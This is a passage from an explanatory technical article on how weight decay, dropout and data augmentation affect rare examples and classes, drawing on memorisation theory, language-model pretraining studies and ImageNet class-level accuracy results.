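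Feldman calculates how much a learner's error rises if it does not fit examples that are the only one from their subpopulation. He uses 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error. For ten equally common classes, the best achievable error is about 15%. Feldman also shows that the average memorisation score equals the generalisation gap in expectation. A regulariser that narrows the gap therefore reduces memorisation, and the network may then get some rare cases wrong that it would otherwise get right.

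The theory assumes that nothing else in the data reveals the label of a rare subpopulation, and that most labels are correct. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real photographs. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of the data, then compared networks whose sample included a given image with those whose sample did not. On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images.

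On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image clearly improved accuracy on one test image. Training without the memorised images in these pairs lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 test images that had depended on them, and from 76.1% to 73.5% overall. Part of this benefit comes from how people collected the data, because the pairs with the strongest influence were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of these showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical data sets.

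*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) tested how weight decay affects what a network learns from images that appear only once. The researchers trained networks to add up the labels of three small images. Most were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters that each appeared once in the training set. The test examples combined two of these characters, which had never occurred together in training. A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18 without weight decay and 2.87 with a decay of 0.5, although its training loss was below 0.03 in both cases. The researchers tried only these two settings, so we can't tell whether milder decay would do as much harm.

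The experiment also shows that unseen combinations are easier to handle than unseen features. The network could add two memorised characters in a new combination because its design kept the images separate. A network that mixed the three images from the first layer onwards had a test loss of about 23 with or without weight decay.

### When weight decay helps rare classes

There is also good evidence in the other direction. Alshammari, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing*, trained networks on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. They first tuned weight decay for the whole network. Then they retrained only the last layer with a class-balanced loss, which counts mistakes on rare classes more heavily. These are the accuracies in per cent:

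| Training | Over 100 images per class | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 64.1 | 35.8 | 11.4 | 38.4 |
| Tuned weight decay | 76.9 | 44.3 | 12.2 | 46.1 |
| Then balanced loss, no decay | 77.0 | 45.9 | 13.6 | 47.1 |
| Then balanced loss with decay | 72.8 | 49.7 | 31.8 | 52.4 |

Tuned weight decay alone mostly helped the common classes here and barely helped the rarest. Combined with the balanced loss, it nearly tripled accuracy on the rarest classes but lowered accuracy on the most common by about four points. On iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs covering 8,142 species, tuned weight decay alone raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 43.9% to 61.5%.

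A classifier compares the scores of all the classes and picks the highest. Alshammari and colleagues found that, without regularisation, common classes end up with much larger weights in the last layer, so the network predicts them too often. Weight decay penalises large weights most, which makes the rare classes more likely to be picked. This benefit doesn't arise in the fault log, where the prediction for each code, such as a blocked vent, depends only on that code's own weight.

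The small model helps explain why the balanced loss needed weight decay. Counting an example twenty times as heavily has the same effect on the loss as including it twenty times. But if λ is zero, the fraction k/(k + nλ) is already 100% for any k above zero, so the extra copies make no difference. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that reweighting also has little effect on deep networks as long as they can separate the training classes perfectly. According to *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), strong regularisation or stopping training early makes the reweighting matter again, though not necessarily for the better. A small student project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that an L2 penalty restored the effect on one image task but not when the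 classes were imbalanced.

Alshammari and colleagues also tuned their networks for average accuracy, with every class counting equally. Rare classes would count for far less in a validation set with the training frequencies, so an engineer who tuned weight decay on such a set might choose a different strength. For CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, the researchers reported accuracy on the same images they had used for tuning, so the figures are probably somewhat too high. They used a separate test set for a long-tailed version of ImageNet and found the same pattern. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 12.5% to 14.2% with tuned weight decay alone, and to 41.0% after the second stage with the balanced loss and weight decay.

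### Which results carry over to deep networks

The exact fractions do not carry over, even to a model with one more layer. Suppose the prediction for each fault code is the product of two weights, u and v. Weight decay now penalises u² + v², and the cheapest way to produce a given prediction m is with two weights of equal size, at a cost of λ|m|. For a positive rise a, the loss is smallest at

m = a − nλ/k

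or at zero if that is negative. The model now predicts 5 bar for a blocked vent instead of 1.67. If the vent had appeared only once, however, the prediction would be exactly zero. A minor fault worth 0.3 bar needs at least 34 entries before the model predicts any rise at all. Weight decay still favours common features, but here it cuts off weak, rare ones completely.

*The Fair Language Model Paradox* (Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero, 2024) describes a similar cut-off in a simplified language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). In its analysis, the model fails to learn a token that appears k times among n training positions if k is at most about λ²n², where λ is the strength of the penalty on both the last layer and the features that feed it. With the λ and n of the fault log, the model would not learn any token that appears up to about 100 times. *Exploring Deep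 Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) analyses a related simplified network and finds that, under extreme class imbalance, the last-layer weights of all the rare classes merge into one vector, so the network can no longer tell those classes apart.

Pinto and colleagues also trained real language models, with 270 million to 3 billion weights, on film reviews. In their tabulated results, raising the decay strength from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary training loss from 0.051 to 0.068. When every distinct token counted equally, the loss rose more, from 0.066 to 0.163. So the tilt against rare items also appears in real language models, and the ordinary average again hides most of it. But accuracy by token fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, and all these figures are for training data, so they are only weak evidence of harm in use. At a strength of 0.1, the two losses were 0.052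 and 0.070, almost the same as with no decay.

Even without a regulariser, a rare feature's weight can end up too small, because training may stop before it reaches the minimum of the loss, which is what the formulas describe. In the fault log, gradient descent from zero with a learning rate of 0.1 and no decay brings the vent's weight to only 18% of its final value after 10,000 steps, long after the valve's weight has reached its own. The training algorithm also matters. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) reports that Adam and two related methods, used with a common setting in a small language model, gave rare tokens less probability than their true frequency.

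Dropout's equal treatment of common and rare features is much less certain in deep networks. It depends on dropping the inputs of a linear model, whereas AlexNet dropped units inside the network, and a single unit may respond to many kinds of input, some common and some rare. Most memorisation also happens in a deep network's earlier layers, which the small model doesn't have. Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 network, which is a linear model on top of fixed features, and found 38 training images with a memorisation score above 0.25. When they retrained whole networks, they found 18,099. Correcting the last layer's weights may therefore not recover rare cases that the earlier layers failed to learn.

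The prediction of zero for an unseen feature doesn't carry over to deep networks either. A deep network processes an unfamiliar input with weights it learned from other inputs, so its answer may be right, or wrong and confident. As in the small model, the training data contain no example that would correct a wrong answer. The plant's engineers can look up the cracked seal in the list of codes and see that it has no entries. A deep network forms its own features during training, and nobody has a list of them to check for missing ones.

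## Language-model training: dropout abandoned, weight decay reinterpreted, both reconsidered

A language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. Developers first train the model on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, in a long stage called pretraining. Most developers no longer use dropout at this stage, but they still use weight decay.

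### Why a single pass leaves little to overfit

AlexNet trained on its photographs about 90 times, whereas a language model usually trains on each text only once in pretraining, because developers have had more text than they had the compute to use. Each batch is therefore a fresh sample from the training distribution. Until the model is updated on it, the batch works like a small test set, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss on new text.

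Each batch also contains chance patterns that will not recur in other text, and these push the weights slightly the wrong way. If the model trained on the same text repeatedly, these patterns would push the weights the same way each time, and the model would begin to memorise them. In a single pass, the next batch contains different chance patterns, whose effects partly cancel those of the earlier ones.

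The generalisation gap is therefore close to zero. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) confirmed this for GPT-2 Small (124 million weights), even when they trained it without weight decay. The model can still memorise passages that many web pages repeat. It is more likely to underfit than overfit a fact that appears only once, since one training step may not be enough to learn it.

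### Dropout with no gap to close

Dropout switched off half the units in two of AlexNet's layers. The dropout rate, meaning the share of units switched off, fell to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, three language models from around 2019. (In the earlier formulas, p was the share kept.) The 2023 paper on LLaMA doesn't report any dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) tested whether developers were right to give it up.

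Liu and colleagues pretrained two kinds of model, BERT and Pythia. BERT learns to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. They trained it on a sample of 10 billion tokens of web text, with a dropout rate of either 0 or 0.1. Pythia learns to predict the next token. They trained versions with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights on a public collection of texts, with a dropout rate of either 0 or 0.3. They also tried "early dropout", which switches units off only during the first 35% of training.

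The models without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text. Pythia without dropout also did better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. After further training on each task, BERT without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was worse than none. Liu and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.15 on the larger Pythia model and found that it did less damage than 0.3.

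The linear model from the AlexNet section suggests why. In that model, dropout acts as a penalty that keeps the weights below the values that fit the data best. This is useful if it closes a large generalisation gap, but after a single pass through the data there is almost no gap to close. The same reasoning doesn't apply to fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), which often makes several passes through a small data set. Liu and colleagues used dropout when fine-tuning all their BERT models.

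Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in BERT after pretraining. An editing method that adjusts the weights succeeded more often in the model trained without dropout, while one that adjusts the activations worked equally well in both models. They suspect that dropout makes a network store several separate copies of a fact, so an edit has to change them all. If so, dropout would make it harder to correct a dangerous error in a finished model, but this is still a hypothesis.

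The results agree across both kinds of model, which makes them fairly convincing for models of this size, but the largest had only 1.4 billion weights. The paper is also carelessly written in places. It describes BERT as the base version in the main text but the large version in the appendix.

### Weight decay as a change in the course of training

Weight decay has not become as useless as dropout, which suggests that it does more than close the generalisation gap. D'Angelo and colleagues trained the same image classifier on sets of between 10,000 and 5 million small images, with the amount of computation fixed, so the network trained on the smallest set 500 times and the largest once. Weight decay lowered the test error at both extremes. With 500 passes, the network still fitted every training image. With one pass, there was no gap to close, and weight decay seemed to speed up learning instead.

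D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser (a penalty on large weights), although they write "seldom" instead of "never" in their closing section. In their view, it helps by changing the course of training. Their claim is about how weight decay works, and they don't deny that it can narrow the generalisation gap.

For image classifiers trained over many passes, they first show that the penalty alone can't explain the benefit. They trained networks with the same λ but different learning rates, then finished every run with the same small learning rate. The runs ended with the same training loss and the same total size of weights, and therefore the same L2-penalised loss. But their test errors differed, and only runs that started with a large learning rate reached the lowest errors.

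The proposed explanation depends on noise. A classifier that already gets every training image right can still lower its loss by growing its weights, which makes its answers more confident. As the loss approaches zero, so does the gradient from each example, and the random differences between batches hardly move the weights any more. Weight decay stops the weights from growing. The training loss then levels off above zero and the noise continues. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that, on average, the noisy network settles near a minimum of

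L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + ησ²‖J(θ)‖²

where J lists how fast the outputs change when the weights change, and σ is the strength of the noise. The middle term is the ordinary L2 penalty. Nobody programs the last term, which comes from the noise and favours networks whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Weight decay matters because it keeps σ from falling to zero. At the end of training, engineers can remove the noise by lowering the learning rate or averaging the weights over many steps, and the network keeps the benefit.

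To test the conjecture, D'Angelo and colleagues varied the learning rate η and weight decay λ together on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Pairs with the same product ηλ gave similar test errors, and the best product was about 0.005. This fits the diagonal of good settings that Loshchilov and Hutter found. The experiments support the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

Weight decay works by a different mechanism when the model reads each text only once. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small with AdamW and set λ to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The runs with weight decay had a higher loss for much of training but a lower loss at the end. Adam's steps are roughly the same length whatever the size of the gradient, and a step of a given length changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. The effective learning rate is therefore about η/‖θ‖, and weight decay raises it by keeping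 ‖θ‖ small.

A bound for simple linear problems shows why this first hurts and then helps. After t steps of gradient descent, the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at most roughly

(1 − ημ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + ησ²

where θ₀ is the starting point, θ* the best set of weights and μ a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. A higher learning rate shrinks the first term faster, because the network gets away from its random start sooner, but it also increases the second term, which comes from noise. While the learning rate is high, the noise hides the faster progress. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and then the noise fades and the progress shows.

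D'Angelo and colleagues trained models without weight decay, using a learning-rate schedule that copied the effective learning rate of runs with decay. The loss curves matched throughout, so a different schedule could in principle replace weight decay. But the matched runs broke down midway in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format most developers train in, which has 7 bits for the fraction instead of the 23 in the 32-bit format. With longer texts and a learning rate of 0.001, every bfloat16 run without weight decay failed late in training, and weight decay prevented the failure.

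This account would also explain why weight decay lowered AlexNet's training error, as its creators reported. However, it is based on small experiments, and D'Angelo and colleagues say they lacked the resources to run truly large ones. The concern about rare features also remains. With their settings and λ = 0.1, a weight whose gradient stayed at zero would shrink to about 19% of its original size by the end of the run.

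### Less decay towards the end

If weight decay mainly helps the model along during training, there may be little reason to keep shrinking the weights as training ends. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, multiplies the decay by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜ²λ/η_max)θₜ − ηₜuₜ

where uₜ is the update that the training algorithm computes from the gradients. Once the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, each step shrinks the weights at a hundredth of the peak rate. AdamW would still shrink them at a tenth.

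Apte illustrates the difference with the loss (a/2)(w − c)², which is lowest at w = c. Under ordinary weight decay, gradient descent settles at ac/(a + λ) instead of c, because the gradient steps and the decay shrink in proportion. Under the scaled rule, the decay shrinks faster than the gradient steps, so w eventually reaches c.

The fault log is an example of this, with a = k/n. Ordinary weight decay left the blocked vent's weight at 17% of its full value. Under the scaled rule, with the learning rate at a tenth of its peak, the weight would move towards 67%. But with only two entries in 10,000 to move it, it would change very slowly, and training might end long before it got there.

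Apte tested the scaled rule on four language models with 73 to 932 million weights, each trained on between 18 and 197 billion tokens. The training algorithm was Muon, which many developers have adopted since 2025 in place of AdamW. The scaled rule lowered the loss on held-out text for all four models, from 2.675 to 2.630 for the largest, and reached the standard rule's best loss in 22% to 29% fewer steps.

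Both rules used λ = 0.1, so tuning λ separately for the standard rule might remove some of the advantage. According to Apte, Defazio had already proposed the same scaling for a different reason, and the company Thinking Machines Lab has used a decay of this form to train a large model called Inkling.

### When text runs short

Overfitting returns if developers run out of new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold a year while web text grows by only 3%. To simulate a shortage, they trained their models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens.

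With the usual λ of 0.1, a model with 300 million weights improved at first and then got worse. Larger models did not solve the problem. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes. The best λ was 0.8 for the smallest model, with 150 million weights, and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. The loss now fell steadily with size, following roughly

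0.05/N + 3.43

where N is the number of weights in billions. By this estimate, even an infinitely large model could not get below 3.43 on these 200 million tokens.

Averaging the predictions of several smaller models worked better. For models with 300 million weights, the estimated limit was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when each model was trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay. This fits the bias-variance picture, because averaging already reduces the variance and so allows each model to follow the training data more closely.

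The best recipe combined both approaches, and Kim and colleagues estimate that it needs 5.17 times less data than the standard one. That saving comes from the whole recipe, not just weight decay. To estimate it, they compared the limits of fitted curves, which describe infinitely many infinitely large models, rather than models that anyone has trained.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to collect models for averaging that takes less compute. They trained a heavily regularised model with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, and saved a copy at the end of each cycle. They made weight decay strongest when the learning rate was lowest, the opposite of Apte's rule, so that the weights would settle just before each copy was saved. They estimate that their largest run used the data about 12.9 times as efficiently as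 an ordinary baseline. Eight separately trained models had already reached about 10 times.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly compared weak and strong weight decay in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 257 million weights on 100 million tokens. The loss on held-out text was 3.88 with λ = 0.1 and 3.42 with much stronger weight decay. A model with a loss of 3.88 is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 48 equally likely tokens, compared with 31 tokens at a loss of 3.42. They also retuned the learning rate for the stronger setting, so weight decay may not account for the whole improvement.

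Strong weight decay also removed a diffusion model's advantage over an ordinary language model. Diffusion language models, which learn to restore randomly masked tokens, had seemed to cope better with repeated text. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the diffusion model scored 3.60 at λ = 0.1 and the ordinary model scored 3.88 (lower is better). With strong weight decay, the two were roughly level at 3.48 and 3.42.

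Weight decay this strong may harm the learning of rare tokens. As the previous section described, Pinto and colleagues saw almost no harm to rare tokens at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 1 the training loss on them was clearly worse. The best values Kim and colleagues found are close to 1 or well above it. The comparison is rough because the effect of λ also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, but reporting the loss separately for rare tokens would be an easy way to check for this harm.

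### Data augmentation for repeated text

Data augmentation is harder for text than for photographs, since changing one word often changes what should come next. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tried several ways around this on a model with 150 million weights and only 75 million tokens. When they replaced tokens in the input, for example, they kept the original text as the correct answer. These are the lowest losses on held-out text:

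| Augmentation | Lowest loss | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Read half the texts backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move a middle part to the end in half the texts | 3.947 | 16 |
| Sometimes predict up to five tokens ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5% at random, read backwards and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

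Random replacement was the best single method. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a mask clearly marks a missing token, whereas with random replacement the model must infer from context which tokens are reliable. Methods that worked alone could interfere with each other when combined. Replacing 15% of tokens at random while training the model to predict several tokens ahead gave a loss of 3.995, barely better than no augmentation, probably because the random tokens corrupted the context needed for those predictions.

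Chen and colleagues used a λ of only 0.033, while Kim and colleagues found 0.8 best for a model of the same size, though with more text. Augmentation may therefore have provided regularisation that stronger weight decay would also have provided. Xu and colleagues tested this more directly. They started with strongly regularised models and added a second loss on a randomly masked copy of each text. The improvement ranged from 0.006 for their smallest model to about 0.03 for their largest two, compared with 0.105 for masking in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Xu and colleagues estimated that masking still helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

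### Dropping whole layers

In September 2026 a team mostly from the chip maker Cerebras argued for a different kind of dropout. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, studied layer dropout, which skips whole layers of the network for randomly chosen texts. A language model consists of a stack of such layers, and each adds its output to its input. With h as the input to layer l and f as the layer's calculation, layer dropout computes

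hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + m · fₗ(hₗ)/(1 − p)

where p is now the probability of skipping the layer, and m is 0 if the layer is skipped and 1 otherwise. When m is 0, the input passes on unchanged to the next layer.

Unit dropout randomly sets units to zero, choosing independently for each unit at every token. The zeros are scattered, so computers can rarely save time by skipping them. Layer dropout makes one random choice per layer for each text, and the computer can skip the entire layer when it is dropped. Layer dropout is used here mainly to save computation, so the results don't contradict the finding that unit dropout hurts single-pass training.

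Elhoushi and colleagues got the best results with a rate that rose from zero in the first layer to a maximum in the last, and fell to zero everywhere by the end of training. The average rate is then a quarter of the initial maximum, so a maximum of 0.4 saves about 10% of the computation. These are the losses on held-out text for models of three sizes after the same number of steps:

| Computation saved | 271 million weights | 503 million | 906 million |
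|---|---|---|---|
| None (no dropout) | 2.294 | 2.110 | 1.953 |
| 5% | 2.304 | 2.110 | 1.951 |
| 10% | 2.312 | 2.116 | 1.955 |
| 20% | 2.361 | 2.147 | 1.983 |

Most settings made the loss slightly worse, but less so for larger models. Elhoushi and colleagues claim that a 5% saving also improved the loss for both larger models, although by their own percentages the middle model's loss was 0.03% worse. Across all their experiments, on models of up to 8.2 billion weights, they report savings of up to 25% with a similar or lower loss.

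Layer dropout also makes the finished model easier to shorten. Without it, stopping even one layer early raises the loss sharply, while a model trained with it can drop several layers with only a small increase. Developers can use this to produce text faster, using some of the layers to draft a few tokens and the full model to check them. This robustness to missing layers does not ensure that the model will handle unusual inputs well.

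### What average loss and benchmark scores leave unknown

The main measure of success in all these experiments is the average loss on held-out text from the training distribution. Suppose one token in a million belongs to a rare but dangerous kind of text, and a new regulariser raises the loss on those tokens from 1 to 11. The probability the model gives the right token falls from 37% to less than 0.002%, but the average loss rises by only 0.00001. Kim and colleagues found that their estimated limits varied by up to 0.02 between repeated runs, 2,000 times that increase.

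A change to training can improve the average loss while making predictions worse for many tokens. When Xu and colleagues added masking to their model with 1.4 billion weights, the average loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The loss fell by at least 1 on 6.61% of held-out tokens, but it rose by at least 1 on 5.41%, cutting the probability of the right token to about a third of its previous value or less. Masking did not cause all these changes, since two runs of the same training method would also differ on many tokens. The researchers examined the tokens whose loss fell most and often found rare names, mixed scripts or broken words just before them. For a safety assessment, the tokens whose loss rose most would be at least as interesting.

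Benchmarks add some information about what a model can do, but the scores are noisy at this scale. Xu and colleagues reported their largest improvement on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score 50%. Masking raised accuracy from 45.1% to 55.3%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model with the lowest loss raised the average score on five benchmarks from 41.0% to 42.9%, but its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 56.0% to 53.2%.

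Neither measure gives the probability that a model will respond dangerously to a rare request. A held-out sample of 10 million tokens, the size Xu and colleagues used, would contain only about ten tokens of a kind that occurs once in a million. Developers also train their models further before release, which changes how the models respond. A later section describes the different methods needed to estimate rare failures after release.

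## ImageNet classes that get worse while the average improves

The test photographs for an image classifier are sorted into classes, so it is easy to check whether accuracy fell on some classes while the average improved. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) did this for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier with 50 layers, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*. They trained it on ImageNet many times, varying the strength of one regulariser, and measured its accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes.

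The augmentation was random cropping, as in AlexNet, but with crops of varying size. Each crop keeps a random share of the picture between a lower limit and 100%. A limit of 100% means no cropping. At 8%, a common setting, a crop may show only a small detail. The researchers lowered the limit from 100% to 8% in steps and averaged the results of 20 networks at each step.

Average accuracy rose as the limit fell, but accuracy on "barn spider" dropped from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. ImageNet has 50 test photographs per class, so a drop of 22 points means 11 more mistakes in that class. Each drop lowers the average over all classes by only 0.022 points.

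Such losses can also carry over to a different task. Balestriero and colleagues froze every layer of the ImageNet networks except the last, which they retrained on a version of iNaturalist with 10,000 classes. Accuracy on class 8889 was 70% when the ImageNet training had used no cropping and 30% when it had used the strongest cropping. This is one class out of 10,000, so it doesn't show how common such losses are.

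### How many classes really get worse

To count the affected classes, the researchers compared networks trained without cropping with networks trained at the 8% limit. They used Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than random variation between training runs would explain. With 20 runs on each side, the test statistic for a class is

(μ̂₀ − μ̂₁) / √(σ̂₀²/20 + σ̂₁²/20)

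where μ̂₀ and μ̂₁ are the average accuracies without and with cropping, and σ̂₀ and σ̂₁ are the standard deviations between runs. Balestriero and colleagues found a significant loss in 4.4% of the classes at the 95% confidence level and in 2.1% at the 99% level, which makes 44 and 21 classes. The version they published later that year gives 4.5% and 2.6%.

With 1,000 tests, some classes will seem worse by chance. If cropping had no effect on any class, we would expect about 50 false alarms at the 95% level and 10 at the 99% level. So the 44 classes flagged at the 95% level are not evidence of harm by themselves, and about half of the 21 flagged at the 99% level could be false alarms.

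But cropping does have an effect, since it raises the average, and a class that truly improves will seldom show a significant loss by chance. In the published version, Balestriero and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network, and found a significant loss in only one class (0.1%). Cropping must have helped nearly all the others. Most of the 44 losses in ResNet-50 could be real, but we can't tell from the count alone.

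The evidence for the largest losses is much stronger. The Bonferroni correction, a strict remedy for multiple comparisons, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. A class then needs a test statistic of about 4.3 to count as worse. Even if the standard deviation of barn spider accuracy between runs were five points, a drop of 22 points would give a statistic of about 14.

However, the t-test accounts only for random variation between training runs. All the networks classified the same 50 photographs of barn spiders, and another 50 might have given a different result. When accuracy is near 50%, an estimate from 50 photographs has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

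### When a crop no longer matches its label

Balestriero and colleagues tested how well crops preserve the label by giving cropped test images to six trained networks. On average, the networks began to fail when less than 30% of the picture remained. They could still recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, but for others accuracy started to fall at around 50%. The same classes were sensitive to cropping in all six networks, so averaging their predictions would not remove the problem. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of whether a label still fits, though, because a person might recognise a crop that the networks do not.

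The researchers also prove a theorem about transformations that change the true label. Let f* give the right answer for every image, f be the trained network and t a random transformation. Suppose that

Σᵢ Eₜ[‖yᵢ − f*(t(xᵢ))‖²] > 0 and Σᵢ Eₜ[‖yᵢ − f(t(xᵢ))‖²] = 0

The first condition means that the old label yᵢ is no longer correct for some altered images. The second means that the network still gives all of them that label. The theorem states that f then differs from f*, however large the training set, because the network is wrong on the images whose correct label has changed.

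This result doesn't explain the lost accuracy by itself. It assumes that the network fits the altered images perfectly, which a real network may not do. More importantly, it proves errors on altered training images, while the accuracy losses were measured on ordinary photographs. For example, a network could wrongly label a picture of a graduation cap "academic gown" and still recognise every gown.

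In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) argue that augmentation lowers accuracy on some classes because crops from one class can look like ordinary photographs of another. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, and ImageNet also has a class for wheels. The network learns to answer "car" for such pictures, so accuracy on the wheel class falls.

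A small change in the training data can be enough to lower a class's accuracy. Suppose 100 close-ups of a certain kind are labelled "wheel" and 90 are labelled "car". A network that matches these frequencies gives "wheel" a probability of 53% and predicts it every time. If stronger cropping adds 20 such close-ups from photographs labelled "car", the probability of "car" rises to 52%, and the network predicts "car" every time. We should therefore expect the largest losses in classes that the network could already barely tell apart.

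### What better labels change

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, or an object that fits two classes, but the original labels allow only one answer. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the networks with ReaL, an improved set of labels for the test photographs. Other researchers had created ReaL by collecting possible labels from large vision models and asking people to judge them. With ReaL, an answer counts as correct if it matches any accepted label.

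Much of the harm disappeared with the new labels. The number of classes that lost more than four percentage points at the 8% limit, compared with their own best setting, fell from 83 with the original labels to 37 with the new ones, and none of the 37 lost more than 11 points. For the 50 classes with the largest losses under the original labels, the average loss shrank from about five points to one. Accuracy on barn spiders in these experiments fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, close to the earlier result, but under the new labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

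Kirichenko and colleagues then looked at which mistakes became more frequent. They left out animals, whose labels are especially unreliable. They sorted the confusions in the most affected classes by how similar the two confused classes are in meaning and how often both labels fit the same photograph.

| Type of confusion | Share | Example | Increase in that confusion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
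| Fine-grained: similar but distinct objects | 53% | frying pan taken for wok | 3.4 |
| Co-occurring: objects often seen together | 21% | academic gown taken for mortarboard | 18.4 |
| Ambiguous: nearly the same class | 16% | "sunglass" taken for "sunglasses" | 13.0 |
| Unrelated | 10% | bath towel taken for pillow | 4.4 |

The ambiguous cases are hardly mistakes. Cases with co-occurring objects are harder to judge, because the more generous scoring can hide a real failure. Strong cropping raised by 8.4 percentage points the share of "assault rifle" photographs that the network classified as "military uniform". If a photograph shows both, either answer counts as correct under the new labels. That is reasonable for testing whether the network describes photographs correctly, but a system meant to find rifles would have missed one if it answered "military uniform".

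Similar losses appear with other networks and augmentations. Kirichenko and colleagues used RandAugment, which randomly shifts, distorts and recolours images, to train a vision transformer, a design adapted from language models. Average accuracy rose by about 0.5 points, but a minority of classes lost about 4 points. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) reports that ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2S lost accuracy on certain kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST as random cropping got stronger. A SWIN transformer began to lose accuracy only with stronger cropping than the other two.

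### Class-specific augmentation

Balestriero and colleagues tried to protect the classes that cropping harms by leaving their images uncropped, but accuracy on those classes fell just as before. They concluded that cropping the other classes was enough to bias the whole network.

Kirichenko and colleagues explain the failure differently. If the network takes wheels for cars, the engineers need milder crops for cars, not for wheels. The researchers therefore looked for classes that the network wrongly chose more often as cropping got stronger. For each of the 10, 30 or 50 classes where this increase was largest, they picked the crop limit that gave the fewest mistakes in total, counting both missed members of the class and wrong claims of membership. All other classes kept the 8% limit. These are the accuracies in per cent:

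| Cropping | All 1,000 classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% limit for every class | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| 60% limit for every class | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| No cropping for harmed classes | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Adjusted limit for 10 classes | 76.70 | 54.99 | 77.84 |
| Adjusted limit for 30 classes | 76.70 | 55.48 | 77.82 |
| Adjusted limit for 50 classes | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

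Adjusting 50 classes recovered nearly half of the accuracy difference between the 8% and 60% limits on the affected classes, and lowered the overall average by only 0.11 points. Leaving the harmed classes uncropped lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points, possibly because the network then received close-ups only from other classes and learned to assign close-ups to those classes.

The recovery is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same test photographs to choose the crop limits and to measure the result. The adjustment also has to happen during the main training. When they applied it to a finished network for five extra training passes, accuracy on the affected classes fell slightly, to 53.4%.

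Finding the right strength for each class is still an open problem. *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026), a study of augmentation with computer-generated images, also suggests that a single augmentation strength may not suit every class, but leaves class-specific strengths to future work.

### Why weight decay needs another explanation

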